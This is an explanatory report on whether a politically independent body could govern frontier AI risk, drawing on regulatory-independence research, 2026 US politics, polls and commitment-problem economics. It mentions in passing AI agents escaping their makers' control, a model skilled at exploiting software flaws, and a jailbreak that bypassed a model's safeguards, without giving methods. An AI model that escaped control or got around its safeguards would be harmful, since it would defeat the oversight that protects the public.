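# Can a politically independent body govern AI risk?

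## What a politically independent body is

A politically independent body is a public organisation that can make and publish decisions without direction or reprisal from elected politicians. Central banks are the best-known example. Competition authorities, financial supervisors and telecoms regulators in many countries work on similar terms, as do some scientific panels that have no binding powers. The people who run such a body are appointed, and voters cannot remove them.

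Many people want a politically independent body to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI agents that escape their makers' control. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, argues that the United States needs a non-partisan agency guided by expertise, because companies can plan around rules they dislike but not around rules that change every four years. Governments have mostly built weaker bodies so far. The US has a small testing centre inside its Commerce Department, and the United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts that writes reports.

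### Politicisation and depoliticisation

Scholars use "politicisation" in two senses. In public administration it concerns staffing, and Moynihan's *Administrative Backsliding Accompanies Democratic Backsliding* describes it as basing civil service personnel decisions on party ties, personal connections or ideology instead of merit. Other political scientists say an issue is politicised when the public starts to care about it, opinion polarises and more groups join the dispute. Either can happen without the other. AI could dominate an election while a government testing laboratory still hires engineers on merit, and a minister can fill an obscure agency with friends without the public noticing.

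Depoliticisation moves a decision from elected politicians to experts, fixed rules or outside bodies. Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, sorted the ways of doing this into three tactics. They thought the word misleading because a decision still has winners and losers after it moves. The move changes where people make the decision and how far voters hold politicians responsible for it.

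Politicians set broad aims for a politically independent body and delegate the daily decisions to its appointed members. The UN General Assembly did something similar in August 2025, when it assigned the assessment of evidence on AI to appointed experts rather than national delegates.

With the rule-based tactic, politicians commit themselves to a formula that leaves little to decide in individual cases. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) gives the example of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models above certain thresholds of computing power. The main threshold was 10^26 operations in training. No official had to judge whether a particular company deserved scrutiny, but someone still had to choose the threshold, and the next president revoked the order.

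Flinders and Buller call the last tactic preference-shaping, which means persuading people that a matter is not, or should not be, open to political choice. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026, Spain's representative quoted his prime minister: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). That line leaves room for political choice about how to govern AI, but it excludes the largest question, whether to keep building the technology. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the panel's preliminary report. He argues that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, so an attempt at neutrality became a political act. He concedes that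 the report names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, so he objects more to its framing than to its findings.

Flinders and Buller wrote mainly about ministers, and Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation* faults their scheme for overlooking actors outside the state. This gap matters for AI because some AI companies have written rules for themselves, which they can undo even more easily than a president can revoke an order. Anthropic once promised not to train models above set levels of capability without proven safeguards. In February 2026, as Wallsten recounts, it dropped the categorical form of that promise, citing competitive pressure.

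Politicians may also give decisions away to escape blame. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) reviews literature in which governments move unpopular choices into places that voters see less clearly and control less. An expert body created for that reason might be competent, but the politicians who set it up would have no particular interest in its being open about what it does.

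### Independence in law and in practice

Formal independence is the set of protections written in law. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index that scores these protections under four headings. The first covers how long an agency's leaders serve, who appoints them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can be reappointed. The second covers relations with politicians, particularly whether a minister can overturn the agency's decisions. The third covers money and organisation (where the budget comes from, who controls staffing), and the fourth covers the agency's powers. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) leaves out powers, which is the right choice for this report because an agency can have large powers and no freedom in using them, or the reverse.

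Actual independence is how far a body decides for itself in practice, regardless of how independent it is by law. Hanretty and Koop define it as the degree to which an agency makes day-to-day decisions without threats or inducements from politicians and without considering what politicians would prefer.

How well does one predict the other? Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European regulators in which the link was positive but weak, and not statistically significant. The fitted line was

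actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence,

with a standard error of 0.43 on the slope, so the data cannot rule out a slope of zero. Formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator had more freedom in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong statutes and little freedom.

Sixteen cases is a small sample, and Hanretty and Koop got a different result from a wider sample of agencies in seventeen Western European countries. They found that formal independence is an important determinant of actual independence, alongside the rule of law and the number of veto players (actors whose agreement a government needs before it can act). To cover so many agencies, they had to measure actual independence indirectly, by how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of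 government and how quickly chief executives turned over. These measures can pick up dismissals but not an agency head who keeps the job for ten years by guessing what the minister wants. Together, the two studies suggest that legal protection helps but is a poor guide to how independent any single agency is.

The American testing centre shows how a body's actual independence can change through an informal request, without any change in the law. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who say that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

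### Independent of whom?

"Independent" is an incomplete word until somebody adds what the body is independent of. For AI there are four candidates.

A politically independent body is most obviously independent of the government of the day. *Democratic Oversight*, an account of how to design a digital regulator, divides this independence into three parts: the agency takes no instructions from the government, no other government agency controls its budget, and the government can remove its leaders only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Most US agency heads lost the last of these, called for-cause protection, in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss them at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve.

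Independence from parties is different from independence from ministers. A body can be free of the minister's orders and still serve the minister's party, or the opposition, if its board members are loyal to that party. Some American commissions address this by allowing no more than a bare majority of members from one party, which balances partisans rather than excluding them.

Industry can also compromise a regulator's independence. Capture occurs when a regulator gradually comes to serve the companies it oversees, a theory the economist George Stigler put in its classic form in 1971. Mukunda's example is Boeing, which lobbied for a more relaxed Federal Aviation Administration before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Companies can capture a regulator without bribery because they have the expertise and the data, and they can offer its staff their next job. Delay can make capture worse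 in a new field. Wallsten cites a model by the political economist Steven Callander in which policymakers try to learn enough to act before the industry is powerful enough to shape the rules.

Independence from foreign states comes up mainly with international bodies. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN panel, arguing that the expert Russia had nominated kept close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. The United States voted no, and the Inquirer reported that its delegation refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

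Making an agency more independent in one way can make it less independent in another. Ministers can't cut off the money of an agency that lives on fees from the firms it regulates, so indices of formal independence count fees as a protection. But the agency then needs those firms to prosper. Maggetti found a related pattern. He expected regulators to be weaker in countries where business and government work closely together, but they were more independent from politicians there. Hanretty and Koop quote his remark that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters" and suggest, as an explanation, that relying on the industry may strengthen an agency's position against the government.

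The UN panel has a version of this problem. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel got its distance from governments but no budget of its own. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for staff support "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector, provided the contributions are made public. Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the panel should also keep its distance from big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main job at one, probably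 because much of the expertise is there.

### Four kinds of body

People who call for "an independent AI body" may mean any of four kinds of body. How much protection each kind needs depends mostly on what it can do to someone who dislikes its work.

A **reporting panel** gathers evidence and publishes it. The UN panel is to produce one report a year, which the General Assembly describes as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members serve in their personal capacity for three years, must disclose conflicts of interest, and may include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Governments can ignore a report they dislike, so they have less reason to attack the panel, and it has less need for legal protection. The report's text is what needs protecting. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the older UN-backed body that assesses climate science, governments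 approve the summary for policymakers, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. Some contact with governments is still useful to a panel, since those in power may not read a report that no government asked for.

An **evaluator** tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It needs more protection than a panel because its findings are about named products. A bad result can embarrass a company, delay a release or contradict a minister who has praised the firm. An evaluator needs access to the models, the ability to keep technical staff whom companies would pay far more, and the freedom to publish. CAISSI has trouble with at least two of these. The Associated Press found that it had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader after one director was hired and fired within days, and had $10 million a year, about an eighth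 of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press also reported that some people think closeness to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That may be true, and an evaluator is of little use if nobody listens to it, but the money would come from the office with the most reason to care which results are published.

A **standard-setter** writes the technical rules that define an adequate test or a safe enough product. It may have no power to punish anyone, but once a law or contract refers to its standard, companies must meet it. Companies threaten its independence more than ministers do, because ministers seldom read draft standards, while companies know the most about the subject and can afford to send people to every meeting. Its independence therefore depends on who sits on the committees, who pays them, and whether outsiders can see the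 drafts. One organisation can do several of these jobs. For example, the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

A **regulator** can fine a company or block a product. Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights seemed to want something closer to this when it called for a new AI oversight body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). A decision to block a frontier model could cost its developer billions, and the developer will complain to the government. So a regulator needs the full set of protections: secure terms, a budget that the government cannot cut in retaliation, and decisions that no minister can reverse. It also needs the most supervision, because it uses coercive power that nobody elected it to use. Courts must be able to review its decisions, and legislators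 must be able to question its leaders and change its mandate, which is the set of goals, powers and limits they have given it.

In practice, legal protection does not follow this logic closely. Gilardi and Maggetti report that energy and telecoms regulators, and to a lesser extent other economic regulators, have markedly stronger legal protection than those for food safety, medicines and the environment, although all of them can hurt a company. The usual explanation is that governments needed to reassure private investors in newly opened markets. An AI safety regulator would resemble a food or medicines agency more than a telecoms one, so a legislature that copied the nearest precedent would probably protect it less.

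### What makes a body credible

Independence is worth having only if other people believe in it. A credible body, in the sense used from here on, passes three tests.

Companies expect a politically independent body to apply its rules, including to them, even when that is inconvenient. Current American policy is not designed to create that expectation. In September 2026, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

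The public must believe a politically independent body's findings, whether they are reassuring or alarming. That is hard when some 67% of Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, according to a Pew figure that Mukunda cites. People may also disbelieve a body that is strict with companies if they think it is strict only with the government's enemies.

The party that loses an election, or loses the argument over creating the body, also accepts that the body will continue to exist. It may dislike the body's decisions and try to change its mandate by legislation, but it doesn't try to abolish the body or fill it with its own people at the first chance. This is the hardest of the three conditions to meet, partly because of why governments create such bodies. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) found that governments delegate because they want their promises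 to be believed and because they fear that a successor with other preferences will undo their policies. An agency created to constrain the next government gives that government a reason to remove the constraint. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) describes European politicians who came into open conflict with independent regulators they had set up themselves, and who sometimes publicly questioned whether they should have delegated the powers at all. The American record in AI is short and discouraging. By Wallsten's count, the AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. The UN General Assembly may soon decide, at its eighty-second session, whether the UN panel's terms of reference continue.

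## Party politics and public trust in AI policy

A party that loses an election is more likely to leave an AI body alone if AI has not become a test of party loyalty. AI had not quite become such a test in the United States by late September 2026. Large majorities of Democratic and Republican voters wanted regulation, and senators from both parties had tried to write it. But President Trump had rejected new rules, one of his advisers had called a leading developer "woke", and his administration had forced that developer's best models offline with no official explanation at the time. The parties disagreed internally as well as with each other, and much of the argument was about who should have the power to stop a model.

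### The executive order of June 2

The Trump administration took office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way and rescinded Biden-era requirements, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter. Some of its officials also treated AI safety as a cause of their political opponents. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" because it had argued for state and federal rules, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). He had earlier called the company "woke". Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, argued that month that the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left.

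The Pentagon then wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic sued in response.

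Relations improved for a while after Anthropic released Mythos in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. According to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), Mythos also helped prompt a draft executive order on testing. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes weeks of conflict inside the White House over an early draft that required 90 days of testing. Trump was due to sign a version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

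He signed a weaker order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in private on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. One clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

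Cameron called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, but it did little for political independence. Every official it puts in charge works for the president, and the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has only a consulting role.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan trace what happened next to a June 11 call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials while discussing something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

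The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m. It invoked export controls, which require a company to get permission to send sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic needed government approval to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. American rules count sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody.

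The directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

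Fortune (2026) reported that the administration let Mythos return first, on June 26, and Fable late on June 30. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, wrote that the decision followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. Fable was back in service on July 1.

### The dispute over motive

Accounts differ on whether the administration acted for safety reasons or to punish Anthropic. Sacks wrote that it had acted reluctantly because Anthropic would not fix the jailbreak, and he denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted him, answered that the mistrust on all sides must have had some influence. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

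Some of the evidence supports Sacks. Officials were worried about Anthropic's handling of Mythos before anyone found the jailbreak. The government had approved the company's list of 111 trusted organisations, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that officials considered export controls at that point and held off after Anthropic cut off the firm. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

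On the other hand, the administration acted against only Anthropic after a warning that covered all the companies. That looked like favouritism until late June, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies at the government's request, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit earlier that month, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot explain everything, though it may still explain the 90 minutes.

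Outsiders had no good way to find out why the government had blocked Fable. It had given no official explanation by June 18, when two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick. They asked what analysis officials had done beforehand and what "principled distinctions, if any" the department drew between one company's models and another's. An independent regulator might also have blocked Fable, but it would normally have had to give reasons that a court could review and that people who distrusted either Trump or Anthropic could check for themselves.

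The episode also drew similar criticism from the right and the left, which was unusual. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion after the administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August and kept it secret. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) disputes that the June order was a change of course, arguing that this administration already governed through broad presidential discretion outside the ordinary rulemaking process. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never meant the powers behind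 it for AI systems open to the public.

### The president, Thune and Sanders

AI became a much bigger political story in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Altman and Elon Musk in calling for slower development. AI-related shares fell worldwide on September 14, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

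Trump replied that day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was the third day running that he had pushed back against calls for regulation, Scribner reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and that critics of AI and data centres were helping China. Trump wanted to keep the decision himself, which directly rejects an independent body, but he was not arguing for leaving AI companies alone, since his administration had just shown that it would stop a release.

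John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, took a different approach. He was working on a bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gold's sources told her it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". The negotiators discussed requiring companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

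Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until a new cabinet department was in place. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Both men wanted far more than Klobuchar was negotiating for.

None of these plans would have taken the decision away from the president. Gadinis (2026), a law professor, points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the head of Sanders's department or Thune's office at will. A law could therefore create strong powers over AI and leave them under the president's control. Gadinis concludes that private standards and auditors are the better route, but that depends on whether private bodies can be independent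 of the companies.

State AI laws caused another dispute. Many Republicans and many AI companies want a federal law to stop states from writing their own AI rules (preemption). Trump demanded "only One Rulebook" in December 2025, which annoyed many prominent members of his own movement, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. When the White House tried to add a temporary ban on new state AI laws to a defence bill, the House Republican leadership backed it. Thune called the idea controversial and said that both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*.

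Democrats also disagreed about preemption. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page draft that would freeze state AI laws for three years and make the most powerful labs open up their models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

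Outside Congress, the coalition for regulation crossed party lines. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the progressive Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Solender (2026) described their effort as a rare moment of cooperation.

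*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29, the day of a voluntary industry accord, that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

### What voters say they want

Polls show much less partisan disagreement among the public than there is in Washington. The most detailed polls come from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, whose *Common Ground 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,509 adults nationally between February 11 and 26. Respondents read about each proposal and thought it over before answering. The national results were as follows.

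| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 85% | 79% | 80% |
| Require new AI that makes critical decisions, for example on loans or hiring, to pass a government test first | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| Let the government audit such systems already in use | 77% | 73% | 74% |
| Negotiate an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | 77% |

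The widest gap between the parties is six points. A further survey, conducted between May 27 and June 25, covered 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Support for the agency ranged from 66% to 85% among Republicans and from 76% to 89% among Democrats, so majorities of both parties supported it in every state and district surveyed.

These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. The participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded. Respondents who have just read about a proposal may also like it better than voters who first see it in an attack advertisement. The proposed agency would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", define best practices, recommend policies and enforce regulation. An agency controlled by the president would fit that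 description as well as an independent one, so the result shows that respondents want oversight but gives little evidence about whether they want it to be independent.

*Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, a poll from an advocacy group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), also found that most respondents favored regulation. In states with competitive Senate races, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. The first option is easy to agree with because "guardrails" could mean anything from a label on a chatbot to a ban on new models.

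By spring 2026, neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters between April 17 and 20 which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. About 13% of Republicans chose the Democrats. Fewer people would probably choose the other party on a fully partisan issue such as abortion.

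Wording matters most on international questions. In a poll of May 15 to 18, Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Voters split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans for acting alone. Yet 78% of Republicans in the Maryland survey had favoured an international treaty on large-scale AI. The most likely reason is that the Maryland researchers asked people to accept or reject a treaty, while Fox offered national independence as the alternative. Opponents of a global AI body would offer the same alternative in a campaign, so support for such a body is more fragile than support for a domestic agency.

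In a late-2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Worry rose more among liberals (13 points) and Democrats (10 points). If that continues, the parties' voters could diverge on AI, even though majorities in both now favour regulation.

People who distrust AI don't necessarily trust the government to regulate it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on March 30, found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement about it. Pew found that 67% doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, while a different survey found that 80% want a federal agency. If both figures hold for the same public, at least 47% of Americans want the agency and doubt that the government can do the job. Some of them may think that weak oversight is better than none, while others may want an agency unlike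 the government they have. Either way, a new AI body would start with plenty of public support but little confidence in its competence.

### Whether AI can stay out of party conflict

Optimists about an independent body point to the splits inside each party. Trump and Sacks oppose new rules, while Hawley wants a vote on some and Thune has negotiated over a power to block models. Klobuchar and Trahan have worked with Republicans on national standards, while Sanders wants to halt development. A divided party finds it hard to campaign on an issue, and its leaders may be glad to hand the decisions to someone else. The April poll, in which neither party was clearly ahead, fits this view. So does the House letter about Fable, in which Republican signatories questioned their own administration in defence of a company that the administration's advisers had called left-wing.

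Pessimists answer that AI involves too many issues that parties already fight over. Seven in ten Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to cut jobs, and deciding who should pay for lost jobs involves taxes and welfare. Parties also fight over speech, and Trump has already signed an order against "woke AI". The Pentagon dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and testing a model's abilities cannot settle how much of either a country should accept. The Fox result on international coordination is the clearest sign in the polls that an existing party division can reappear in AI policy.

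The polls cannot settle which side is right, partly because the Maryland researchers and Fox News finished them by late June, nearly three months before Trump declared the president to be the only guardrail. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from their party's leaders. If Republican support for an agency was still near 79% after that post, the optimists would have strong evidence. A fall to 50% would suggest that the earlier agreement existed only because the parties had not yet chosen sides.

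The record in Congress favours a middle position. Senators from both parties made the most progress when they discussed biological and nuclear catastrophe, which hardly anyone defends. They had more trouble with preemption, which takes power from the states. A body that tests models for a short list of catastrophic dangers would therefore have a better chance of bipartisan support than one that also handles jobs and political bias. It would still need protection from the president, and Republicans have little reason to vote for that while a Republican is in office. Some may reconsider because a Democratic successor would inherit the power to pull a model off the market in an evening.

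## Why governments delegate power, and what delegation has achieved

Many politicians have given up control of interest rates, though they seldom give up a power they enjoy using. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010) reports that, by one legal measure, none of 21 advanced economies had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, while 13 of 26 did in 2003. Most of that change came from countries that handed their monetary policy to the European Central Bank. Economists explain such decisions with the theory that a government can get a better result, by its own standards, if it cannot go back on its promises. The case for an independent AI body relies on the same theory, and most of the evidence on whether it works comes from central banks.

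### The commitment problem

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a country would be better off if nobody built there, because protecting the houses would take expensive dams and levees. The government says it will not pay for them. But once houses are there, the government would rather build the levees than let the houses flood. People expect this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the flood plain would prevent both the houses and the levees.

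Even an honest, farsighted and well-informed government that wants what its citizens want can go wrong, because people act on what they expect it to do later. By the time it decides, they have already acted, so it has no reason to consider how their expectations of its decision affected what they did. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today stops being the best once people have relied on it.

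Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expect, and k the amount by which the government would like output to exceed its normal level. Employers and workers agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. Only a surprise has this effect. The government wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

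loss = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation. The second is the loss from missing the output goal, and λ measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives an equivalent version with unemployment in place of output.

The government chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to π to zero gives

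π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, and therefore π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ).

People understand the government's position and correctly expect the inflation it will choose, so πᵉ = π. Substituting this into the equation gives π = λk. The surprise, π − πᵉ, is zero, so output doesn't rise.

For example, if λ = 1 and k = 2, the government's best choice is 1% inflation when people expect none. People can work that out, but if they expect 1%, the government's best choice becomes 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, it becomes 1.75%. Expectations and policy match only at 2%, where inflation already hurts enough that the government doesn't want to add more.

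| What the government does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises people who believed a promise of zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps a binding promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Chooses freely, as people foresee | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The government would do best by fooling people, but it can't do that regularly. Among the outcomes that can last, the binding promise is better than freedom to choose policy. A government that cares more about jobs (a higher λ) ends up with more inflation and no additional jobs.

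Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out when a government would keep its promise on inflation just to protect its reputation. In their model, people who catch the government in a surprise expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. The government compares what it gains by cheating now with the loss from one bad period later, which it multiplies by a discount factor q between 0 and 1. With their loss function, the gain and the later loss are equal before discounting, so discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain and a promise of zero inflation always fails. A less ambitious promise can succeed, and the lowest inflation that reputation can support is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate under free choice. That is about 5% of the free-choice rate if the government values the next period at 90% of this one, and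 a third of it if the government values the next period at half.

The exact result depends on the loss function. With the numbers in the table, a government that cheats gains 2 now and loses 4 a period later, so any government that valued the next period at least half as much as the present could keep a promise of zero. In both versions, reputation works worst for a government that cares little about the future, which may well be true of one that expects to lose the next election.

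Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society delegate the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the notation above, this banker has a smaller λ, so inflation, which equals the decision-maker's λ times k, is lower.

The drawback is less flexibility in responding to shocks. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 2 if the central bank did nothing. A banker who shares society's preferences (λ = 1) lets prices rise a little more than people expected, so output falls by only 1, while a banker who cares only about inflation lets output fall by the full 2. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. Giving inflation slightly more weight than society does lowers average inflation and barely worsens the response to shocks. When a banker already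 cares about almost nothing but inflation, average inflation is close to zero, so becoming even stricter hardly lowers it and worsens the response to shocks.

A central banker can respond to changing circumstances in a way that a fixed rule can't. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that a simple rule, such as a fixed rate of inflation, may even be worse than leaving the government free to set policy, because output would fluctuate too much. Because AI changes so fast, this is an argument for delegating to people who can exercise judgement.

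### An illustration with AI safety

The same reasoning applies to a developer and a government that can block its models. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

A developer can do safety work on a model before finishing it. Suppose the work costs the developer 3 and prevents 8 in harm to the public, for a net gain to the country of 5. The government announces that it will block any model whose developer has skipped the work. But the government loses 10 if it blocks a finished model, through lost investment, angry users and complaints that it is helping China.

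If the developer skips the work, the government can block the model and lose 10, or allow it and accept a harm of 8, so it allows the model. The developer foresees this and skips the work to save 3. The public then suffers a harm of 8 that the developer could have prevented for 3, even though the government may have meant its threat when it made it.

Now suppose the decision belongs to a body that the developer believes would block the model. The developer would lose far more than 3 from a block, so it does the work. The body then has nothing to block, and nobody loses the 10. But a body whose threats are believed has little to show for its existence, which could make its budget easy to cut.

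This result assumes that the developer would lose more than 3 from a block and knows what work will satisfy the body. It also assumes that the body can tell whether the developer did the work, and that the work removes the harm. Most importantly, the body's incentives must differ from the government's. If a minister can punish the body for blocking a model, by cutting its budget or dismissing its head, the body also stands to lose something like 10. It will give way for the same reason the government would, and the developer will know this.

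Protection from ministers is not enough either, because an official whom nobody can dismiss may still give way if he hopes to work for the developer or thinks the harm is exaggerated. Rogoff's central banker is useful because he dislikes inflation, and job security only lets him act on that dislike. An AI body would similarly need staff and a mandate that gave them strong reasons not to let a dangerous model through.

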